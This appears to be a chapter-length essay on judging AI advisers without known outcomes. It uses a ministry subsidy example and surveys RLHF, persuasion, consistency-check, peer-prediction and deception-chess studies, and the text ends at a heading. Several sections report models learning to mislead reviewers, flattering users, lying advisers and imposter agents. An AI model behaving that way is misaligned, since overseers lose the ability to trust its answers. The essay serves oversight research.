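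In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab team's published diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found errors in the analysis of all but one of the samples the team had classed as full successes. In half of those samples, the predicted pattern matched the measured one too poorly to be evidence of what the sample contained.

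The most common error, in two thirds of the samples, concerned how atoms are arranged in the crystal. The software had predicted compounds in which different metals, such as magnesium and nickel, each have their own fixed places, but in many known materials with the same ingredients, the metals occupy the same places at random. For one target, Mg₃NiO₄, the ordered arrangement would have added lines to the X-ray pattern, but those lines were missing. The pattern fitted a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for many years.

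In other cases, X-rays cannot easily distinguish an ordered arrangement of atoms from a random one. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the two arrangements give nearly the same pattern. One A-Lab sample containing both elements is closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

A measurement that matches the prediction for a new material is weak evidence if a known material would match it equally well. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must first rule out known ones that could have formed from the same ingredients. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because checkmate is unambiguous.

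According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, a co-author of the A-Lab paper, replied in December 2023 that a human could do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, upholding 36 of the 40 successes that the platform had reported and calling the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this work.

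The critics were therefore right that the paper had not shown the materials to be new to science. It is harder to say whether the A-Lab made the compounds it set out to make. Part of the disagreement may be over whether a randomly mixed version of a predicted compound counts as that compound. Leeman and colleagues also worked from points read off published graphs, which are less accurate than the original measurements. For some samples, a different kind of measurement could settle the question.

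Unlike the protein contests, the A-Lab had no independent judge. The same software directed the experiments and decided whether they had worked, so the success rate depended on its own analysis. Outsiders could object because the team had published the patterns. Juelsholt (2026) makes a similar complaint about MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new materials, arguing in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that it predicted compounds already in its training data.

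### What the ministry can test

Some parts of the subsidy plan do have results. Suppose the subsidy costs 2 billion a year. If the ministry ends it in three equal cuts, one at the start of each year, it will pay another 2 billion. If it makes the same cuts four months apart, it will pay about 0.67 billion. The slower schedule costs about 1.33 billion more, which an official can check in a few minutes. The calculation assumes that people keep buying the same amount of fuel and that world prices don't change. The first year's bills will show how far off those assumptions are.

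An adviser's examples can all be accurate and still mislead if they are selective. Ten correct examples of riots after rapid subsidy cuts are weak evidence that such cuts cause riots if the adviser left out twenty rapid cuts without riots. To find such omissions, a reviewer has to search for cases the adviser didn't mention, which takes longer than confirming the ones it cited.

The ministry can run a trial on part of the plan. If the plan includes cash payments to poor households, officials could choose by lot which districts receive them three months early, then compare how much families spend on food and transport. As in Kenya, this would measure an average effect over a short period. It would not work well for the fuel price, because drivers would fill their tanks in the next district. It also could not measure the risk of national unrest, because protests can spread between districts.

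Neither these checks nor the monthly forecasts can show whether the extra 1.33 billion prevented any riots. Even if officials knew it had prevented one, they might disagree about whether the money would have done more good in hospitals. On both questions, the ministry has to rely on what people think of the adviser's argument.

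## How far can human approval stand in for a result?

An adviser can win approval with a right answer or with a wrong answer that looks right. A chess program can't win a game by explaining its moves well, because explanations don't affect whether a position is checkmate. When human judgement replaces the result, a system can improve its score without giving more right answers.

### Two ways to reach the same approval rate

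Suppose reviewers approve 90% of an AI system's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If 60% of its answers are right, they approve 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of all its answers. The developers then train the system until reviewers approve 75%. The system may now be right more often, or its errors may be harder to spot.

| | Answers that are right | Wrong answers that reviewers approve | Approval rate | Approved answers that are right |
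|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 66% | 82% |
| After training, if it gives more right answers | 75% | 30% | 75% | 90% |
| After training, if its wrong answers are more convincing | 60% | 52.5% | 75% | 72% |

Developers who see only the approval rate can't tell whether a model's answers have become more accurate or its wrong answers have become more convincing. If the wrong answers have become more convincing, an approved answer is less reliable than it was before training.

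Companies train chatbots partly on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. People's choices are a proxy for quality, with known biases. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), researchers who analysed one set of these comparisons found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one benchmark it also made unsupported claims, empty rhetoric and other misleading language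 more common.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Researchers need tasks with known answers to test whether human approval can diverge from accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers paid 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge the work of models before and after RLHF. Those judging answers had three minutes and could read the passage. Those judging programs had ten minutes and could run them on tests they wrote themselves.

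After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. In two versions of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Reviewers judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

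The trained reading model invented statistics that reviewers found persuasive. It also argued consistently for its choice, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In the programming task, the reward was based on the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that reviewers wrote for themselves. In one example, its program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58% but failed the reviewer's first test. The trained model's code was also more tangled, so reviewers had to rely on tests instead of reading it. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

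The experiment has serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined its code and found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The model being trained received only the start of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human reviews.

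Wen's team reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that training the reward model without the passage is realistic, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. The critics seem right that the reading results are weak evidence of how training turns out at a well-equipped company, and the original paper had presented its set-up as standard. But a reward model without the passage does resemble people judging a subsidy schedule, where nobody has a document that contains the answer. The critique also weakens the programming result less. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

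The corrected run is also some of the best evidence in favour of human approval. Its reward model had learned from ordinary users' choices between chatbot answers, and training against it still raised accuracy by 23 points. The answer key for the reading task also came from people, with three to five readers per question and no time limit. People can judge such answers well if they have the passage and enough time. They can often do so even for answers they couldn't have produced, just as weaker chess players recognised Fischer's ideas once someone led them through the moves.

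### Persuading people without being more accurate

On most policy questions, nobody has the equivalent of the passage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems change people's minds on such questions. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the shifts with those of a control group that chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

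The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had outperformed them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

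The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experimental groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

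These listeners were online volunteers who discussed a topic for about 14 minutes, and nobody paid them to find errors. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after several months. A careful official with a day to check a memo might be harder to persuade, but the experiments show that how convincing a person finds a case is a poor guide to whether its claims are true.

An official can limit the effect by looking claims up, but this is harder when there are many. Suppose 4 of a memo's 37 claims are false. If the official checks 5 at random, she has about a 46% chance of finding at least one false claim. Checking 15 raises this to about 89%. Choosing at random matters because a system trained on her approval could otherwise learn which kinds of claim she usually checks.

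### Reviewers who have already seen the answer

Looking things up helps less if the reviewer already expects the system to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each participant first made a guess, then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers had told them that most, but not all, of the AI's answers were correct, and 75% were.

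After this work, the participants were right 73 to 74% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. Online research made them more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A fact that supports one step of a wrong answer can seem to support the whole answer. The bias also appeared in a later group paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. Giving half of the participants a list of AI-written questions to research didn't help either.

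Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 of the others. The scores of those who saw the AI's answers were much closer together. Ten people are too few to settle much, but the pattern fits the idea that the AI's answers were pulling everyone towards the same mistakes. If so, adding reviewers who have read the same answer would do little to catch those mistakes.

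In an earlier study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a weaker AI system before giving a final answer. A typical participant who began at even odds ended up about 82% confident in the system's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. Their approval was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right, and part of the difference arose because the system sometimes argued for the right answer during the conversation. Seeing arguments for both options, a simple form of debate, made people more accurate when the system was wrong.

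As a precaution, reviewers can do their research and write down a conclusion before they see the system's answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because reviewers can often guess that answer. Someone asked to check whether an AI system is safe, for example, knows which answer would favor the system and its developer.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

People may be able to identify a wrong answer when nobody can identify the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such rejections. For example, a difficult medical case might have four possible diagnoses, each belonging to a different specialty. A cardiologist may not know what the patient has but be certain that it isn't heart disease.

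For each case, the researchers choose one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the diagnosis in her field is the right one. If she says no, she has ruled out one of the three wrong diagnoses, and each of the three was equally likely to come up. A system that gives the right diagnosis never picks the one she has ruled out. A system that gives a wrong diagnosis picks it one time in three and avoids it two times in three. If *A* is the system's accuracy and *q* is the share of cases in which it avoids the rejected option, then

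*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × 2/3, which gives *A* = 3*q* − 2.

For *K* options, the formula is *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If specialists reject one option in each of 1,000 cases and the system avoids that option in 900, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. This matches the 100 cases where the system chose the rejected option, since 70% accuracy means 300 wrong diagnoses, and about a third of these should match the rejected option.

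A rejection carries less information than the right diagnosis. With 1,000 rejections, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the researchers knew the right diagnosis in all 1,000 cases. Matching that precision would take nearly four times as many rejections. But one time in four, the question goes to the specialist whose diagnosis is right, and that specialist says yes. Collecting 1,000 rejections would therefore also produce about 333 cases where the right diagnosis is known, and combining the two brings the standard error down to about 1.9 points.

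The method assumes that specialists are chosen at random and that their rejections are correct. Small departures from these assumptions matter because the formula multiplies any error in *q* by three. The table shows the effect for a system whose true accuracy is 70%.

| What happens | How often the system avoids the rejected option | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, correct rejections | 90% | 70% |
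| Specialists mostly reject implausible options, so wrong diagnoses match them half as often | 95% | 85% |
| 5% of rejections rule out the right diagnosis | 87% | 61% |

The specialist never needs to see the system's diagnosis or its argument, so the system can't persuade her or bias her research. This may be a bigger advantage than needing less expertise. Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks, where known answers allow a comparison, and on medical and financial questions.

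The result is still a track record, and it identifies an individual answer as wrong only when the system happens to choose the rejected option. The method also requires a fixed list of options that includes the right one. A lawyer could tell the ministry that a one-year phase-out would breach a loan agreement, which would be a good reason to drop it. But no specialist is responsible for judging whether three years is best, so the schedules left after every objection are only the ones nobody could rule out.

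### When approval is good evidence

A reviewer's approval is evidence that an answer is right only if she approves right answers more often than wrong ones, so even an expert's approval is no evidence if she approves everything. If she approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, her approval triples the odds that an answer is right. If she instead approved 48% of wrong ones, Wen's later figure for wrong programs, her approval would not quite double the odds.

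Measuring those two rates requires answers that somebody else has established. The ministry could give its reviewers old policy memos with deliberate errors, such as an invented precedent or a wrong total, and count how many they catch. This would expose careless reviewing, but planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a system learns to produce. Wen and colleagues found this with an automated detector. It almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on errors that arose from RLHF. The ministry would also have to repeat its test whenever the developers retrained the adviser on reviewers' approval, because retraining may change how convincing the adviser's wrong answers are.

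If the officials look up the memo's figures and precedents before reading the adviser's conclusion, their approval can be good evidence that those details are accurate. Their approval of the memo's claim that a slower schedule prevents riots mainly shows that they find the argument convincing. Nobody can measure how often they wrongly approve such claims, because the ministry doesn't know whether any past claims of that kind were true.

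## Can contradictions and disagreement expose errors when no outcome exists?

The ministry can find some of its adviser's errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose one official asks the adviser for the chance of riots under the three-year schedule and gets 10%. A colleague separately asks for the chance of no riots over the same three years and gets 70%. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, though neither official can tell which.

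Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for a rule that the right answers to several questions must satisfy, whatever those answers are, and check whether a system's answers satisfy it. For instance, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Someone who knows little about football can apply that rule, so the method suits systems that are better than the people checking them.

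### One chess position, two evaluations

The chess engine Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues tested whether it gave the same rating to positions that must be equally good.

| Rule | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling changes nothing | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
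| Playing the engine's own recommended move barely changes the rating | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move changes nothing | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions changes nothing | 400,000 | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

These rates are low, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120. In one position, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

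Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. Fluri and colleagues found many more failures by searching for them deliberately. Their program repeatedly altered the positions with the largest contradictions, and the share of rotated boards whose ratings differed by more than 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. A random sample had understated the problem, as it had with the ring attack on KataGo.

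A system can also be wrong without contradicting itself. If KataGo misjudges a ring of stones the same way however the board is rotated, it will pass the rotation test.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

For forecasts, the rules come mostly from probability theory. Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

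| Rule | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A forecast of a sports record or running total moves only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

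Under Bayes' rule, two ways of calculating the chance that two events both happen must give the same answer. Suppose an adviser estimates a 20% chance of riots, a 30% chance of an oil price spike, and a 40% chance of riots if the price spikes. The chance of both is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. If the adviser also estimates a 30% chance of a price spike if there are riots, the other calculation gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

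The last row of the table looks worse than it is, because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two routes. A gap of 4 percentage points therefore counts as a strong contradiction, while the first rule allows a gap of 20. GPT-4 probably did do worse on Bayes' rule, but the table doesn't show by how much. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency, because asking the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong contradictions as rewording it.

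The legal tests are the closest to the ministry's problem, because lawyers may disagree about the right decision even after the case is over. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made some records worse, for example by adding an earlier crime, and asked again. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the real record and granted it on a worse one. We can see that something is wrong with these answers without knowing whether the suspect would have reoffended.

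In a second legal test, a smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

The bail test works because everyone accepts that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect. The ministry would struggle to find such a rule for its main question. Some economists might dispute even a reasonable-sounding rule like "a faster price rise never makes riots less likely", because one sharp increase could leave protesters less time to organise. Undisputed rules, such as the one about adding up to 100%, test the adviser's arithmetic more than its understanding of the country.

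### Newer forecasters still contradict themselves

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures a contradiction by the money someone could make from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, and will bet at those odds, a gambler can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, because only one party can win.

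Researchers checked models' probability forecasts against ten consistency rules. They counted a failure when someone betting against the inconsistent forecasts could make a guaranteed profit at least as large as if the model had given 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% on 58% of one set of questions and 52% of another.

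Paleka and colleagues also checked whether consistent forecasters were more accurate on questions that had resolved. Over all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score (where lower is better) was 0.62 on one set of questions and 0.49 on the other. A rule about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. The rule about opposites gave 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The study compared only a few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, so these correlations don't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate.

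The most recent test, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), gave GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model, web search and asked it questions from ForecastBench along with their opposites and other related questions. The squared error for opposites was 0.047, which corresponds to a pair of probabilities that adds up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. The studies used different questions and measures, so they don't show how quickly consistency is improving, but a forecaster that answers each question separately still has nothing to keep its answers consistent.

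### Removing the contradiction without fixing the error

Yuan and colleagues give an example of why contradictions are hard to repair. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse.

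This kind of repair, called projection, can't make the forecasts worse as a group. In the example, it lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by at least 0.005 whatever happens in the election. That gain is small, and Yuan and colleagues also found small gains on real questions when they compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations of the adding-up rules |
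|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model reconciles the forecasts, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| A language model trained to reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

The second method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten runs, which applies no rule, improved accuracy more than projection did. The trained model did best, but Yuan and colleagues had trained it on the outcomes of earlier questions as well as on consistency, and had let it read the forecaster's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from evidence about the world.

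Training a system on consistency alone could make it worse. A forecaster can avoid contradicting itself on opposites and rewordings by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy particular consistency rules, which made it more consistent on those rules but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

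The ministry can treat its adviser's contradictions as a warning that the adviser doesn't know something. If the developers train the contradictions away without improving the adviser's knowledge, the errors remain but officials lose that warning. Paleka and colleagues suggest a partial defence: a second system that keeps generating new checks it predicts the forecaster will fail.

### Asking a second model

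Consistency checks compare a system's answers with each other. Another option is to compare them with a different system's answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one language model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They recorded how low a probability the second model gave to the words. If the first model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that gives "1941" a high probability will give "1942" a low one, however high a probability the first model gave it.

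The signal's score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, while the first model's uncertainty scored 0.59. The second model did not have to be much better than the first. Some of the best results came from pairs of similar-sized models built by different developers, probably because their training had left them with different misconceptions.

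On trivia questions, a better checker helped. Pairs of models with a large gap in accuracy scored 0.78, while pairs with a small gap scored 0.59. One pair of almost equally accurate models scored 0.42, worse than guessing, apparently because both lacked the same knowledge. On school mathematics problems, surprise scored only 0.62. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two answers scored 0.90, but took more computation.

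Gorbett and Jana used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the checker was always at least as accurate as the model it checked. So their results provide little evidence about whether a weaker model could find a much stronger one's mistakes.

### Two models that are each right 90% of the time

A second opinion is less useful the more often the two models are wrong together. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 900 right. If their errors are independent, the second model will be wrong on about 10 of the first model's 100 errors. If the second model shares 60% of the first model's errors, it will be wrong on 60.

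| | Independent errors | Second model shares 60% of the first one's errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 | 900 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 | 0 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 60 of 920 (6.5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The more errors the models share, the more often they agree, so a second opinion looks more reassuring as it becomes less useful. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many errors they share. Two models that agree on 92% of questions may be the pair in the middle column, or they may make independent errors and each be right about 96% of the time, in which case only about 0.2% of their agreed answers are wrong. Telling these cases apart requires a sample of questions with known answers. Separate arguments in a safety assessment can share an error in the same way.

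*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against a third if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, mostly with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. This 60% is a different quantity from the one in the table, because two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always give the same answer.

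Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size. After controlling for these similarities, they still found that more accurate models shared more errors with each other. This may be partly because strong models fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Replacing two models with more accurate ones would reduce each model's errors, but it could also make their agreement a weaker check on the errors that remain.

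Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong where the grader had made a mistake.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't identify the right answer when too few models chose it. Identifying the best model required an answer key, which the ministry wouldn't have.

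### Paying models for informative answers

Voting gives models no reason to be honest. Peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys and online work, tries to provide one by rewarding answers that help predict other people's answers. Reciprocal scoring instead rewards forecasters for matching another team's forecasts.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one of them, the target, is to give its answer. The expert then reads the answer of another model, the source, and makes a new estimate. The source earns

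log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, and two honest models agree on it 80% of the time. If the source answers yes, the expert's estimate that the target will also answer yes rises from 50% to 80%. The source then scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the target answers yes and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it answers no. An honest source averages 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. A source that always reports the opposite of its honest answer matches the target only 20% of the time and averages −0.64.

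A model that lies scores lower here because the target is honest. If both models report the opposite of what they believe, they again match 80% of the time and each scores 0.19. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best choice when everyone else is honest, and that no other stable arrangement scores higher. Another stable arrangement can score the same, as in this example, and the proof doesn't cover models that coordinate their lies.

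The proof also assumes that all the models and experts hold the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic and prove an approximate version for a large and varied pool. Companies often run many copies of one model. Those copies would not be a varied pool, and they might all be dishonest in the same way without communicating.

In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give false answers, then retrained it on peer prediction scores, using an expert model about one-sixtieth its size. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than when it was retrained on direct judgments from a model much larger than the expert. In other tests, AI judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew.

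This is promising for supervising strong systems with weak ones, but the researchers told only one of the four models supplying answers to deceive, so honest answers were a good guide to how the other models would answer. An honest answer also only reports what a model believes, and most of the models can share a wrong belief. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can still score well, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. This works only if the expert can draw the same inference from the answer.

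### Why cross-checks are safer in chess

When two chess engines disagree about a position, or one engine contradicts itself, someone can play the position out many times and see who wins. Leela's 68% and 0% could not both be right, and the 68% was wrong because White could checkmate.

Games can also expose an error that the engines agree on, as they did with the ring of stones in Go. In endings covered by a tablebase, people can count how often two engines are both wrong, which is the number missing from the 90% example.

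The ministry can get some of this benefit when its advisers disagree about facts. If one expects bus fares to rise by 5% and the other by 15%, officials can ask each what share of a fare pays for fuel, then look up the figure. If both say the slower schedule will prevent riots, their agreement adds little evidence unless officials know how often the two make the same mistake about riots. The country has cut its subsidy too few times for them to find out.

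## Can a weaker judge find the truth when the result is hidden?

The ministry can't learn how often its officials choose the better of two arguments about riots, but researchers can study similar choices on questions with known answers. They hide the answer from a judge who couldn't reliably find it alone, and a stronger system advises the judge, sometimes dishonestly. After the judge decides, the researchers reveal the answer and score the decision. For example, they could show a beginner a chess position with seven pieces, let an engine argue for a move, and check the move in a tablebase after the beginner has chosen.

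### A system between two groups of people

The best-known version of this design is sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI system is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The weaker group works with the system and tries to match the stronger group's answers, which the researchers use only for scoring.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early test in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many subjects and time-limited questions about long passages. They did substantially better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. The assistant made mistakes but wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and using such an assistant is probably easier than resisting one that argues for a wrong answer.

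### Two games of Deception Chess

Chess lets researchers add a dishonest adviser and still find out who was right. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed training a program that takes advice from an "oracle" without knowing whether it is friendly or hostile. The program would pick a move before hearing the advice and could change its mind afterwards, so researchers could see whether the advice had any influence.

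In 2023 members of the forum LessWrong tried a version with people. A weak player faced a stronger computer opponent while taking advice from three better players. One adviser was honest and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose. *Deception Chess*, a post by Zane, an organiser who was also the honest adviser, describes the first game. The player, Alex, had a rating of roughly 850, the advisers about 1,550 and the opponent perhaps 1,250. Alex won, despite an expected score of about 9% without advice under the Elo formula.

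Afterwards Alex thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later, but the opponent's position collapsed before he could. At one point he warned of a danger he thought he had made up, to steer Alex away from a queen move that Zane supported. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had probably saved the game. When Zane recommended a pawn advance that would have led to an easily won ending, the others distrusted it because it looked like a sacrifice.

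In the second game, the player was new to chess and lost. By the end he was sure that one adviser had been lying, and when he learned that there were two liars, he correctly guessed the other. But when time was short, he had captured a piece on the first liar's advice, even though the honest adviser called the capture a horrible blunder. The player in the first game had won without knowing whom to trust.

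Alex judged the moves rather than the advisers, and found this much easier than thinking of good moves. This fits Christiano's claim that checking is easier than finding, at least when the gap in skill is small. In the second game the gap was wider, and the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead. They relied instead on general principles, which a dishonest adviser can quote as easily as an honest one.

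The organiser never got beyond these two games, so the results are anecdotes. But a single piece of advice can matter a great deal in chess. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) let a strong engine choose a few moves for a weaker one. One well-timed move raised the weaker engine's average score from 0.51 to between 0.66 and 0.71, depending on how the researchers chose the moment. Two moves raised it to 0.82, a gain of about 260 rating points. A dishonest adviser might do comparable harm by suggesting two bad moves and giving helpful advice for the rest of the game.

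*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) is a larger study, with 14 settings of 20 games each. Four copies of an AI model analysed four candidate moves, read each other's analyses and voted, and Stockfish scored their choices. In some settings, one copy was an imposter that argued for a weak move. Honest teams played better than a single copy, but teams with one imposter played worse. Warning a team about a possible imposter helped when there was one. When there wasn't, the warning did harm because honest members began accusing each other and sometimes themselves.

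A separate program that read the discussions and silently removed suspects worked best. The researchers trained it on discussions where they knew who was lying, and the ministry has no such examples. The study also doesn't test a weak judge, since the imposter and its victims were copies of the same model.

### Debate and consultancy

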